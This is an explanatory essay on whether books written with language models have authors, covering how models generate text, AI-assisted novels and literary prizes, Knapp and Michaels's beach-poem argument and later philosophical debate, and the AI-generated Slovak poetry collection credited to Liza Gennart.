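# Can a Book Written by AI Have an Author? Authorship, Literary Prizes and AI-Assisted Writing

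## What an author is and how a language model comes to write a book

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. Writers now use these models for anything from one invented word to an entire novel. *Genome Tower*, a short story credited to Shamizui, won the 2026 grand prize of the Hoshi Shinichi Award, a Japanese science fiction contest. According to Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature*, a list of such cases, the only disclosed use of AI in the story was apparently to name a fictional disease. According to The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026), a South African novelist who writes as Coral Hart has published 371 titles since February 2025, many of them romances, and can now have AI draft a whole book in one sequence.

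The Hoshi organisers counted *Genome Tower* among the year's AI-assisted winners, and the label also fits all of those 371 titles. A work is AI-assisted if its maker used a language model at any stage, even if the model supplied none of the wording. That category is too wide to settle whether Hart is the author of those novels, whether such a book may win a prize or whether a reader should think less of it. The answers depend on what the model did and on what people mean by "author".

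### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In training, the model receives a stretch of text and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, usually billions of them, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After a great many such adjustments, the model predicts text well, and its makers train it further to respond usefully to instructions.

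A prompt is the text or instructions a person gives the model before it writes. Suppose a prompt ends with the words "the sailors called the disease the grey". The model might give "fever" a probability of 30%, "lung" 10%, and "piano" practically nothing. The software draws one token according to those odds, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the lengthened text. Because chance usually enters each draw, the same prompt can yield a different disease the next time. For a passage of tokens x₁ to xₙ after a prompt c, the probability of the whole is

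P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

A language model generates each token using only the prompt and the text before it. A murder in chapter two can therefore depend on a clue in chapter thirty only if some plan for that clue already exists when the model writes the murder.

This is one reason few people make a novel by typing a single request. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) asked two models for a 10,000-word story in one pass. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came within 20% of that length on only 21% of first attempts, and GPT-5.6 Luna on 74%. Training a model to write books helps only up to a point. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes a fairly small model trained to draw up a plan and then write chapters from it. Its developers used plans they had reconstructed from public-domain books. The model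 scored above much larger ones on their tests of writing quality, but its chapters drifted from the plan as they went on, and very long outputs ended in repetition from which it never recovered.

The usual remedy is to write the plan down and generate the book in parts. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), a study of how to detect novels written by language models, uses a simple version. Given a genre, a century and a word count, the model writes a detailed outline in response to the first prompt and the opening segment in response to the second. Every later prompt contains the outline, a summary of the novel so far and an instruction to continue. When the summary grows too long, the model condenses it.

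However, summaries lose details, and a scar that seemed unimportant in chapter three may be missing from the summary when it matters in chapter twenty. Wan and Chen therefore had the model keep a structured record with three parts: the current state of each character (location, goals, possessions, knowledge), past events that the outline does not mention, and setups the story has not yet resolved, such as a planted clue. The model updates the record after every chapter. It can also search earlier chapters and correct factual slips in them. In 10,000-word stories by the DeepSeek model, this method cut contradictions from 9.3 per 10,000 words in one-pass writing to 6.4. With GPT-5.6 Luna the count fell from 8.0 to 6.8, though an ordinary running summary did slightly better, at 6.7. Neither consistency nor rated quality fell noticeably as the stories grew to 100,000 words, the length of a substantial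 novel. A language model counted the contradictions and rated the quality, so the results are stronger evidence about continuity than about literary merit.

Wan and Chen's system needs only a story prompt and a target length from its user, but Hart provides much more. She told the news agency AFP, in an interview published by The Straits Times, that a bare request for a book produces trash, so she first defines the concept, the style, the characters and the chapter outlines. She prefers ChatGPT for dialogue, Claude for story structure and Grok for sex scenes. The first draft is generally poor. AI revises it for structure, then for dropped plot threads, flat middles and characters whose eyes have changed colour. A human proofreader then removes the remaining signs of machine prose and does some rewriting.

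Selection can matter as much as revision, because someone who keeps one page in fifty makes many literary decisions without writing a line. The poet David Jhave Johnston made *ReRites*, twelve books of poetry, by selecting and editing the output of a neural network, the same type of program as a language model.

### From research to a generated whole

The uses of AI in writing fall into a rough order, according to how much of the final wording the model supplies:

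1. Research. The writer asks how a customs house worked in 1890 and composes every sentence alone.
2. Ideas and names. The model proposes a premise, a title or a disease, and at most a few of its words reach the page.
3. Spelling and grammar. The model corrects words that the writer chose.
4. Line editing. The model rewords sentences that the writer drafted, and the writer accepts or rejects the changes.
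5. Translation. The model supplies all the words of the new version, while the story and its order come from the original.
6. Generated passages. The model composes some stretches of the text, which the writer may then edit.
7. A generated whole. The model composes substantially all of the text, from instructions that may run to one line or to a full outline.

The last two steps produce AI-generated text, meaning wording that came from a language model, whether or not a person edited it afterwards. Many works span several steps. According to Yu, Ruei-Jie Chang got the initial idea for the story "Stargazers" from ChatGPT, had Claude organise and translate a draft in mixed Mandarin and English, and then revised the result. Yana Vagner's "30–70" is clearly at step six. The Russian assistant Alice wrote the climate reports that recur through the story, and Vagner's prompt appears in the opening.

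In Gotham Ghostwriters' *AI and the Writing Profession* (2025), a survey of writing professionals, the most common tasks among AI users were suggesting titles (72%), search (71%), brainstorming (68%) and finding words (68%). Fiction authors were warier of AI than the profession as a whole. While 61% of all writing professionals used AI tools, Publishers Weekly's *New Report Examines Writers' Attitudes Toward AI* (2025) noted that 42% of the survey's 291 fiction authors used AI at least sometimes. Novelists are especially resistant to using it for line editing. University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports on Clementine Collett's survey of 258 published novelists in Britain. About 8% used AI to edit text they had written without it, and 43% felt "extremely negative" about doing so. These surveys may well understate AI use, because writers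 were reporting on a practice that can damage their reputations.

The steps are ordered only by how much the model contributes to the wording. A model that invents the whole plot of a novel but writes none of its sentences is at step two, before one that only fixes the commas, though it has done more to shape the book. Many of the novelists in the Cambridge survey regard editing as deeply creative work, and a writer who accepts a reworded version of every sentence may end up with a book whose phrasing is mostly the model's. The early steps also leave little trace. An AI detector is software that estimates from the text alone whether a language model wrote it, so it has nothing to examine when the model supplied only a premise.

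### Four things the word "author" covers

The word "author" ordinarily covers four roles: producing the words, meaning something by them, answering for them to readers, to a publisher or in court, and receiving the credit and the money. A novelist who works alone fills all four, so nobody needs to tell them apart.

Ghostwriting divided the author's role among different people long before language models existed. Suppose a retired footballer signs a contract for a memoir and talks for forty hours to a ghostwriter, who writes nearly every sentence. The footballer supplies the memories and opinions, then reads and approves the draft, so if the book calls a former manager a coward, the footballer is making that charge. If the manager objects, the footballer must defend the passage in interviews, and the publisher may have to defend it in court. The footballer's name goes on the cover, while the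 ghostwriter gets a fee and perhaps a line in the acknowledgements, so even credit and payment can go to different people.

Novelists use ghostwriters too. Hart knows of authors who hire more than a dozen, according to a Guardian article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026). Writers who use AI can argue that if readers accept a book written by someone other than the person named on the cover, they should also accept one written by software. Hart mentions AI only where a sales platform requires it, and told AFP that "for the last 16 years, nobody's asked me what my creative process was".

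The comparison holds for credit but is weaker elsewhere. A ghostwriter agrees to give up the credit, can refuse to write a false sentence, and can be blamed for writing one, whereas a language model cannot sign a contract or bear liability. Readers also learn from the footballer's name whose life the book is about. A novel has no such subject to vouch for it, and much of what readers admire in a novelist is the invention and phrasing, which a ghostwriter or a model would have supplied.

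The two opening cases divide these roles differently. By Yu's account, Shamizui fills all four, apart from one invented name. In Hart's case, models produce most of the words in the novels. Hart answers for them, and has received death threats and, by her count, tens of thousands of hate messages. She also takes the money, more than US$1 million so far in 2026, while the credit is spread over more than ten other pen names. The remaining role, meaning the words, is harder to assign. Hart decided on the concept, the characters and the outline, but need not have had any particular sentence in mind before it appeared on the screen. The footballer also approved sentences after they were written, but a person who understood them had written them. Philosophers of literature disagree about whether such approval is enough, and about whether a text needs anyone who meant it.

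### How a literary prize works

Prizes give these distinctions practical consequences because a prize has to name a winner, whose gains may go well beyond the money. France's Prix Goncourt pays ten euros, but winning novels commonly sell hundreds of thousands of copies. A win can also start an unpublished writer's career. Automaton's *AI-generated isekai novel that won a literary contest Grand Prize* reported that the publisher AlphaPolis had planned a print edition and a manga adaptation for the winner of its fantasy contest, but cancelled both over the use of AI. Some winners of the Hoshi award went on to win other science fiction prizes, according to Dentsu-ho, a magazine of the advertising agency Dentsu. The award's official site, Nikkei's *第14回 日経「星新一賞」公式ウェブサイト* (2026), lists 29,587 entries and 152 winning works over thirteen rounds, or about one winner for every 195 entries.

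Writers generally enter contests for unpublished work themselves, while publishers often enter books for prizes that honour published work, such as the Booker Prize in Britain. Some prizes depend on nominations or votes instead. In the first round of the 2026 Japan Booksellers' Award, 698 booksellers from 490 shops took part, and in the second, 470 of them read all the nominated titles and picked their top three, according to Honya Taisho's *2026 HonyaTaishoBooksellers’ Award* (2026). How a book is entered affects what organisers can find out if somebody later alleges that a machine wrote the winner. A publisher has usually signed a contract with the writer and worked through drafts, so organisers can ask it what it knows. The organisers of a contest for unpublished work may have only a file and an entry form.

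For the thirteenth round of the Hoshi award, Nikkei, the newspaper that runs it, required stories to be in Japanese and unpublished in any language, and allowed one per person. Both amateurs and professionals could enter, except anyone who had already won the grand prize three times. Groups could enter under one representative. Non-human entrants, including artificial intelligence, could also enter if they had a guardian or agent whom the organisers could contact, so a person still had to answer for a story written by a machine.

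Kim (2026), in *AI가 쓴 소설 쏟아져"⋯日 신인문학상 '존폐 위기'*, a Korean summary of a Nikkei report, explains that in Japanese contests for new writers, critics, newer authors and editors usually sift the entries in one to three rounds before well-known authors choose the winner. The publisher Hayakawa received 1,012 manuscripts for its 2026 science fiction contest, against about 400 in a normal year. Someone at the company guessed that at least two or three in ten involved generative AI, but nobody could check that figure. Entries to contests in other genres grew by 30% to 60%. Paying people to read the extra entries can cost several million yen a year, which has led some to predict that prizes for new writers will dwindle.

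Final judges work partly from shared standards and partly from taste. In *短篇小說組 評審總評*, Tsai Su-fen, a judge of a short story prize in New Taipei City, lists logic, causation, language and plausibility among the standards. Three judges read the sixteen finalists there, and each put a different story first. To keep such choices fair, Nikkei gives its judges no personal information about entrants. Anonymity protects unknown writers from a judge's prejudice, but it also means that judges see only the text, not how it was produced.

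The novelist Ran Satomi judges a prize for young writers at Kanazawa University. The prize had no rule on generative AI, and Satomi regarded entries made with it as a grey area in *小説部門：講評* (里見, 2025). Satomi wrote that judges cannot catch every case of plagiarism or other cheating. Satomi therefore assumes that entrants have acted in good faith, and admits that this is partly a sentimental wish to keep trusting the young.

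## A poem washed up on a beach: whether text needs someone who meant it

Intentionalism is the view that what a text means depends on what its author meant by it. If that is right, it matters a great deal whether anyone meant the sentences that models composed for Coral Hart's romances. The American literary theorists Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels argue for an extreme form of this view in "Against Theory" (1982; in Croatian, *Protiv teorije*). Their main example is a poem that nobody seems to have written.

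A walker on a beach finds squiggles in the sand that spell the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal", a short poem about a woman who has died. The walker understands the words and notices the rhymes without thinking about who wrote them, so meaning seems not to need intention. Then a wave washes in and recedes, leaving the second stanza below the first.

Now the walker wants an explanation. Perhaps the sea is alive, or Wordsworth's ghost haunts the shore, or the marks are a fluke of erosion. From here the argument runs as follows:

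1. Every explanation credits the marks either to an agent capable of intending something or to a mechanical accident.
2. If an agent made them, the poem has an author after all, though a surprising one.
3. If they are an accident, they are not words and only look like words. The walker is then amazed to learn that what seemed to be poetry is not poetry.
4. The walker who read the first stanza so easily had already assumed a writer, perhaps someone with a stick, and noticed the assumption only when the wave upset it.
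5. The beach therefore offers no example of meaning without intention. A text's meaning "is simply identical to the author's intended meaning".

In the story's sequel, a small submarine surfaces offshore, people in lab coats climb out, and one of them looks at the beach through binoculars and shouts that it worked and they should try again. The walker changes their mind once more and accepts that the marks are language. Knapp and Michaels point out that this happened because the walker learned something about where the marks came from, not because of a new definition of meaning. Whether a text has an author is therefore a question of fact.

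Knapp and Michaels rejected the idea that a theory of meaning can supply a method for reading. Their main opponent, E. D. Hirsch, also held that meaning is what the author intended, but he advised critics to look for the intention to find the meaning. His example was the sentence "My car ran out of gas", which could conceivably mean that a railway carriage had rushed out of a cloud of argon. Hirsch thought the words stayed indeterminate until a reader added a speaker. Knapp and Michaels replied that anyone who treats the words as a sentence has already assumed a speaker, and that further evidence only helps to identify who it is.

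They also ask whether computers can speak. They write that the answer depends on whether computers can intend anything, and the beach example doesn't help decide that.

### Where the argument holds and where it slips

An agent and an accident seem to be the only possible explanations for the poem on the beach because erosion has no connection with English. A process that picked at random from 26 letters and a space, all equally likely, would produce the 127 characters of the second stanza about once in 27¹²⁷ (roughly 10¹⁸²) attempts. A language model whose training data included the poem often enough may produce the stanza on the first request, because training has made that sequence of words likely. Wordsworth's choices are among the causes of that output. A model's text is therefore not an accident in the way that text produced by erosion would be, even if the model intends nothing.

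A printing press is mechanical too, and nobody thinks its pages only look like words. But a press reproduces sentences someone composed, while a model also produces sentences nobody has written before, which has no parallel in the beach example.

The most disputed part of the argument is the claim that accidental marks are not words. P. D. Juhl, another intentionalist, imagined a parrot that produces a sentence about water falling from the sky. He thought a listener could understand the sentence as meaning that it is raining and still deny that the parrot had said so. This relies on a common distinction in the philosophy of language between what a sentence means in English and what a speaker means by it on some occasion. Knapp and Michaels reject the distinction, arguing that a dictionary is only an index of how people have often used words in particular acts of speech.

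That may be true of how dictionaries come about. But a translator can put the wave's stanza into French, and needs to know English to do it. Knapp and Michaels can reply that the translator works from the stanza's resemblance to English, but then the dispute is largely about how to use the word "language".

Their claim is more persuasive when applied to interpretation. Cleanth Brooks took the poem's second stanza to express shock at the dead woman's inertness, while F. W. Bateson found consolation in it because she has joined the life of nature. If Wordsworth wrote the stanza, evidence about Wordsworth bears on which critic is right. If the sea produced it by accident, a reader can still understand the sentence about rocks, stones and trees, but it is hard to see what would make either interpretation correct.

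Knapp and Michaels are surely right that the walker assumes, without noticing it, that the poem has an author. The literary scholar Bajohr, in *On Artificial and Post-artificial Texts*, describes it as a standard expectation that an unknown text is the work of a human being, and says readers have always had it. But an assumption can be natural without being necessary. A banknote that turns out not to have come from the mint is not money, but a path through a wood is still a path even if we learn that deer made it and nobody planned it. The beach story shows that readers expect an author, but not whether words depend on their origin as banknotes do.

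The last step also goes further than the story supports. Even if no text could mean anything without an author, the meaning might still differ from what the author intended. Suppose a secretary writes a note, "The meeting is on Tuesday", while thinking of Thursday. If meaning is identical to intention, the note means Thursday, and the colleagues who turn up on Tuesday have misread it. Most people would say the colleagues read it correctly and the secretary made a mistake.

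Intentional writing may also be unreadable. Katz (2023), in *Presence in Language Learning Models*, discusses a passage that the artist Rhea Myers built from negative words and the vocabulary of Wikipedia's article on the digital humanities. Software that scores the mood of a text would classify it as hostile criticism. Myers intended every word to be there, but a human reader sees a jumble of words.

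### Three essays that demote the author

Three older essays reduce the author's authority over a text. None of them leads to the conclusion that a machine can be an author, although people who think so sometimes appeal to them.

In *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946), W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued that critics should not judge a poem by what the poet was trying to do. If the poet succeeded, the poem itself shows the aim, and if not, a critic who looks for it in letters and diaries has stopped examining the poem. They compared judging a poem to judging whether a pudding or a machine works. Their rule is about which evidence critics should use, and it leaves open what can produce a poem. They granted that a poem's words come out of a head and not out of a hat, and they thought readers infer a maker's intention from an object that works. A critic can follow their rule when reading a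 generated poem and still not learn whether it has an author, or who that is.

Roland Barthes went further in "The Death of the Author" (1967). He argued that tying a text to an author closes off its meaning by giving it one final explanation. He described a text as a fabric of quotations from countless parts of a culture, which come together in the reader. This sounds a lot like a description of a language model, and Crooked Timber's *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (2025) makes the connection through *Language Machines*, Leif Weatherby's book on how language works as a system. But Barthes wanted to abolish the author's authority, and calling the model the author would only transfer that authority to the model. People who dismiss generated text because no author stands behind it put authorship back at the centre of literature, as Cybernetic Forests' *Data Prior to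 Language* observes.

Michel Foucault's "What Is an Author?" (1969) asks what an author's name does. A contract has a guarantor and a private letter has a signatory, but neither has an author in the sense that a novel does. Foucault used the term "author function" for the name's role in classifying texts and assigning responsibility for them. A name groups certain books together, leads readers to expect some consistency among them and gives the authorities someone to punish. Hart's pen names group books in this way even though one person uses them all.

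A publisher could print a model's name on a series of novels, and readers might come to recognise its style. The name would then perform part of what Foucault called the author function. But the model would still have nothing to lose if a book turned out to be libellous, and Foucault thought that writings first acquired authors, in the modern sense, when writers became liable to punishment. On his account, a society could decide to treat a machine as an author for some purposes, but it would not have to. Foucault also imagined a culture in which writing circulated without any author function.

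### Meaning as a reader's best hypothesis

Hypothetical intentionalism is an attempt to tie a work's meaning to its author without making it depend on the author's private thoughts. In the version that the philosopher Jerrold Levinson developed in the 1990s, a work means whatever a suitable reader would be best justified in thinking its author intended to convey. A suitable reader knows the language, the genre, the author's earlier work and the public circumstances of publication. If no such reader could guess that a novelist meant a seagull to stand for the Treasury, it does not stand for the Treasury. Levinson left only the kind of work it is, such as a parody or a sincere poem, for the actual author to decide.

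In the beach case, this theory's answer depends on what the reader is justified in assuming. A reader who knows that erosion made the marks is not justified in attributing an intention to anyone, so the stanza means nothing. Alexander Nehamas proposed in 1981 that readers interpret a text through a postulated author, a figure they construct to make sense of it, who need not match the historical writer. If that idea is extended to the beach, the stanza can mean something, because a reader can construct an author for it whether or not one existed.

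A generated novel may need the same treatment, and its meaning would then depend heavily on which author the reader postulates. Suppose a model, asked for a nineteenth-century novel, writes a pious death scene in the Victorian manner. If the reader postulates an author writing in 1870, the piety is probably sincere, but if the author is writing in 2026, it looks like pastiche. The theory can give the scene a meaning once the reader chooses a suitable author, but there may be no fact that makes one choice right. The theory also doesn't make the machine an author, because the postulated author is only a device for reading.

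### Language models on the beach

In June 2023 *Critical Inquiry*, the journal that had published "Against Theory", returned to it with an online forum called *Again Theory*. Matthew Kirschenbaum introduced the forum, which included Lisa Siraganian on accidental language and Bajohr's essay "When in Doubt, Go to the Beach". The forum's subtitle refers to "stochastic parrots", a phrase the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors had used for language models in 2021. They held that models string words together without the communicative intentions people have when they speak.

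Ted Underwood replied in *The Empirical Triumph of Theory* that these critics are looking for the wrong thing. Earlier AI research had tried to imitate individual minds, whereas language models imitate large bodies of writing. Literary theorists spent much of the twentieth century arguing that language is a system that shapes what people can think, and Underwood takes the models' success as evidence for that view. Their success is good evidence that much of what makes prose coherent can be learned from prose, but it does not show that a person who writes a letter means nothing by it, so it does not refute intentionalism about ordinary writing.

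Katz thinks that anyone who holds Knapp and Michaels's view must say that a chatbot's texts are not really texts. Their 1982 essay is more cautious, since it treats whether a computer can have intentions as an open question of fact. A reader could accept the whole beach argument and still believe that a present or future model means what it writes.

Bajohr (2023), in *Dumb Meaning*, looks for a middle position. The symbols in older AI programs had meaning only because people interpreted them, but a neural network builds an enormous record of how words occur together. Systems such as DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from descriptions, also connect words with images. Bajohr calls the result "dumb meaning", which is less than full understanding but far more than a set of rules for arranging symbols. Bunz (2026), in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things*, emphasizes more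 strongly the difference between human meaning and the meaning a model calculates. Bunz argues that the two can look the same on the surface but have fundamentally different places in the world.

Philosophers of language have debated the narrower question of whether a model's sentences have even literal meaning. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that they do not, because they could have it only if the model had certain kinds of intention, which it cannot plausibly have. One reply is that a model's words may get their meaning through deference, just as people who cannot recognise an elm can still refer to elms because they defer to others who can. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that deference can take the place of intention. They accept that the outputs seem meaningful and that readers can gain knowledge from them, as people do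 from a thermometer, which has no intentions.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks this sort of argument applies the wrong test, because whether a model's words have meaning is a separate question from whether the model has thoughts. Words depend on a language that already exists. Grindrod draws on Gareth Evans's account of how a name keeps its reference as it passes from people who know its bearer to people who have only heard the name. Grindrod also uses Ruth Millikan's theory that a word's meaning depends on the purpose for which speakers have kept reproducing it. A model trained on human writing reproduces words that already have such a history.

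Grindrod's argument is more convincing for ordinary words. "Sailor" keeps its meaning when a model generates it, just as a word on a faded sign keeps its meaning after everyone who knew the painter has died. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is stronger for sentences with several possible readings. If a model writes "My car ran out of gas" with no context, there may be no speaker whose intention determines which reading is correct.

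If Grindrod is right, a text can mean something even if nobody meant it. We could then know that a generated novel makes sense and still not know who wrote it.

### Nobody, or the person who wrote the prompt

A simple definition of an author is the person who wrote the text down. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) rejects this definition because Dostoevsky dictated some of his novels and nobody becomes the author of the Bible by copying it out. It instead defines the author as the entity that created the relevant aspects of a text, which depend on the kind of text and its context. For a novel, these surely include the wording as well as the plot. An "entity" could be a machine, but the definition alone does not show that a machine qualifies as an author.

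Perhaps nobody means the text an AI writes. In lecture slides on meaning, Bender (2024) describes communication as a joint activity in which people convey and recognise intentions. Readers do this even when the writer is distant or dead, by imagining the mind behind the text. If there is no such mind, they are mistaken. A good candidate for an authorless text appears in *AI-generated podcasts* (2025), a study of NotebookLM, Google's tool for turning documents into spoken conversations. Given an empty file and told to include a quotation, the model in one case supplied only "xx", and it is hard to name anybody who meant that.

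But words can do damage whether or not anyone meant them. As a young servant, Jean-Jacques Rousseau stole a ribbon and blamed another servant, Marion. The critic Paul de Man suggested that her name might have been just the first sound that came into Rousseau's head. Knapp and Michaels answer that in that case it was only a noise that resembled her name, but Marion still lost her position. Someone who thinks generated books have no author can accept this, because being responsible for words is separate from meaning them, and a publisher may have to answer for a sentence that no one meant. The view that a generated book has no author is much less convincing when a person chose its outline, characters and ending.

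The person using the model could be the one who means the text. Hart decides what a novel is about before a model drafts it, and a person who prompts a model can reject every sentence that doesn't serve their purpose. On this view, the model is an instrument, and the user means the text by adopting it, as people mean the verse they choose for a gravestone.

But a prompt usually settles very little of the wording. Someone who commissions a portrait and specifies the sitter, the pose and the colour of the curtains has not painted it, and a user who asks for "a sad story about a lighthouse" has made fewer decisions than that. Adopting the text as one's own also takes time. Hart's 371 titles in about twenty months come to more than one every two days, and one person could hardly weigh every sentence at that pace.

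Ordinary writers do not weigh every sentence either. Katz asks whose intention a student essay carries when the student is mostly trying to write what the teacher will reward. The teacher may describe the essay's strategy in terms the student would not recognise, yet the student wrote it. So authorship cannot require writers to be fully aware of what they are doing. It seems reasonable to require that they be involved enough to say why a passage is there and to notice if it is wrong. Someone who rewrites a generated chapter line by line may pass this test, while someone who uploads it unread does not. So the person who typed the prompt may be the author of some pages and not of others.

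Institutions can also make it harder to tell who meant a text. Shabelnyk (2026), in *When AI Magic Meets Creative Writing*, examines a Japanese prize, founded in 2022, for short pieces and poems that people write with a tool called AI Noberisuto. The prize's promoters describe the tool as just a supplement to human creativity. But the winners never disclose their real names or appear in public, and Shabelnyk concludes that the prize promotes the tool over the writers.

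### The model

The best argument for counting the model as the author is that it selects the words. It does this more skillfully than many people would, and no person needs to have thought of the sentence first. Research from 2025 makes it hard to defend the common reply that a program that only predicts the next word cannot be aiming at anything.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, completed rhyming couplets. Given a first line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features are patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to particular concepts. The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had produced any of the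 second.

When they then suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted the pattern for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green" and no longer rhymed. The planned last word was therefore influencing the words before it, so a model that outputs one token at a time can still choose an ending in advance and write towards it.

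This shows planning, in the sense that an internal representation of a later word helps determine the earlier ones, but it doesn't show that the model meant anything by the couplet. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, a speaker who means something intends to affect an audience and intends the audience to recognise that intention. Planning a rhyme word has no evident connection with an audience. A chess program also chooses moves for the positions they lead to, and few people think it is telling its opponent something.

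The evidence is also limited. The plan covered one line of verse, and the researchers' method captures only part of the model's computation. Jatin Nainani and colleagues, however, found in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) that Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller Google model, improvised on the same rhyming task. In novel-writing systems that work from an outline, the plan for the whole book is text in the prompt, and a person may have written that plan.

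Human intentions also depend on physical processes, and nobody has found a "communicative intention" by looking at single neurons, so the rhyme experiment cannot rule out that models intend things. To support calling a model an author, researchers would need different evidence, for instance that an internal representation of what a reader will believe guides the model's wording across many situations. Even then, the model would fill only some of an author's roles, and in law only a human can be the author.

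### The developer, the writers in the training data and the reader

The people in lab coats on the submarine resemble the engineers at an AI company, because both built a process that leaves words where other people will find them. Knapp and Michaels treat the appearance of the people in lab coats as proof of an author, but this is convincing only because they seem to have been trying to produce that very poem. The developers of a language model do not know what it will write for a given customer, so they are more like a piano maker, who does not compose what people play. They have a better claim to authorship of features they deliberately trained into the model, such as a polite tone or a refusal to describe certain crimes. If every story from a model ends in reconciliation because its developers rewarded cheerful endings, they have shaped the endings, though they have not written any particular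 story.

The writers whose work went into the training data supplied nearly everything the model can draw on. Raley and Samolsky see this anticipated in a short piece by Jorge Luis Borges, whose narrator says that Borges's best pages no longer belong to any individual, but to language or tradition. When a model reproduces Wordsworth's stanza word for word, Wordsworth is plainly the author. But so many people would share the authorship of a new sentence that crediting them would tell a reader nothing. None of them could say what the sentence was for, and many would object to it. Human novelists also learn from thousands of books, and this doesn't make Jane Austen their co-author.

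The comparison with novelists is imperfect because novelists also draw on their own lives, and because a company can sell a model's imitation of a living writer's style on a scale no human imitator could match. That may be a good reason to pay or credit the writers, but it is not a reason to think they meant the text.

This leaves the reader, whom Barthes put in the author's place. *AI-generated podcasts* grants that in a generated text "authorial intention may be gone, but everything else remains", including the words and what people make of them. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023), in *ChatGPT*, give a more general reason to start from the reader's response. Much of the debate relies on a contrast between appearance and reality, as when Knapp and Michaels hold that the wave's marks only look like words, and Coeckelbergh and Gunkel argue that there are other ways to understand chatbots. A poem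 that consoles someone has done at least part of what poems do. Whether its origin should change anyone's opinion of its worth is a separate question.

However, if finding meaning in a text made someone its author, everyone who understood *Middlemarch* would be one of its authors. Two readers who understood a passage in opposite ways would have written two different passages with the same words. A reader who only interprets a text produces nothing for others to read. That changes when the reader selects and cuts, as David Jhave Johnston did for *ReRites*. Johnston's claim to be the author depends on those decisions, just as the claim of someone who writes a prompt and revises the output depends on theirs.

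## Books credited to a machine or an invented writer

*ReRites* appeared under Johnston's own name, but others who made books with software have put the software's name or an invented writer's on the cover. The precedent is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed* (1984), a collection of prose and verse credited to Racter, a program that William Chamberlain and Thomas Etter wrote. According to the introduction, a computer wrote everything else in the book and people corrected only the spelling. But some buyers of the commercial version of Racter complained that it produced nothing like the book.

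A Slovak poetry collection, a Canadian murder mystery and an Italian essay on political power have since used language models in a similar way. Their makers used related tools but told readers very different things about them.

### Liza Gennart

A language model generated the poems in *Výsledky vzniku* ("Outcomes of Origin", 2020), and the name on the cover is Liza Gennart. The Slovak poet Zuzana Husárová and her husband, the programmer Ľubomír Panák, invented Gennart before the model existed, for what Husárová (2022), in *The creation process of a synthetic textual medium*, calls "a game of mimicry". "Liza" combines parts of their first names, and "Gennart" comes from "generative" and "art". They also gave her a biography as a feminist in her twenties, of Slovak descent, who lived in Vienna and studied data science.

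Husárová and Panák trained their first neural network on back issues of *Glosolália*, a Slovak journal about gender, and it wrote one character at a time. Slovak words change endings according to their role in the sentence, and the output needed thorough editing. To cover for the remaining oddities, Husárová and Panák described Gennart's style as a feminist disruption of male-centred language. *Glosolália* published seven of the poems in 2018.

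In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a model trained on about 40 GB of mostly English web text. Husárová and Panák fine-tuned it, training it further on a smaller set of texts they chose. Husárová asked Slovak publishers for their books and explained that the program would learn the language from the books without appropriating them. Six poetry publishers, a feminist press and three journals agreed, and the couple added older poetry from a free online archive.

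In *Niekoľko poznámok k recepcii poézie umelých neurónových sietí*, a review of the book, Schmarcová (2020) puts this collection at 2,108 works, or 47 MB of plain text. Husárová's own figure is 45 GB, but the average work would then be about twenty million characters long, so the smaller figure is surely right for the text itself. Husárová also writes that the program read the whole collection 60,000 times in about 48 hours, which would be one reading every three seconds. She probably means 60,000 training steps, each using only a small part of the collection.

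For forty of the poems, Husárová and Panák gave the model a keyword or phrase, such as "Mother", "Utopia" or "Neural Network", which became the title. Another twenty poems had no keyword. They also set the length of the texts and how experimental they should be. *Reception of literature generated by artificial neural networks* (Husárová and Piorecký, 2022) calls the second setting by its usual name, temperature. A higher temperature gives stranger poems because less likely tokens have a better chance of being chosen. The software raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If "fever" is three times as likely as "lung", a temperature of 0.5 makes it nine times as likely, while a temperature of 2 makes it only about 1.7 times as likely.

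Husárová then picked the poems "from a river of other generated texts". She writes that if a poem seems to comment on current events, it is because she chose it. According to Schmarcová, the couple corrected grammatical endings and occasionally rearranged lines. They also designed the book as another being's introduction to our world. It has ten poems each on human life, knowledge, nature and technology, followed by the untitled ones.

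One of those untitled poems includes the line "because wet words float out the window", in a translation by the critic Ivana Hostová. The line could be a daring image or a mistake that looks like one. Schmarcová wonders whether many of the book's images are just clumsy language, though she also finds the poems often clearer and better organised than the work of many living poets. She credits the couple with that organisation.

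She compares the effect to a placebo. Readers are holding a book of poems, so they expect poetry and build a meaning from what they find. The walker on the beach did the same with the first stanza. Schmarcová thinks the book could help train critics who rely too often on a poet's life, because it gives them no life to rely on. However, the comparison also suggests that if the meaning comes mostly from readers' expectations, a less carefully chosen set of poems might have worked nearly as well.

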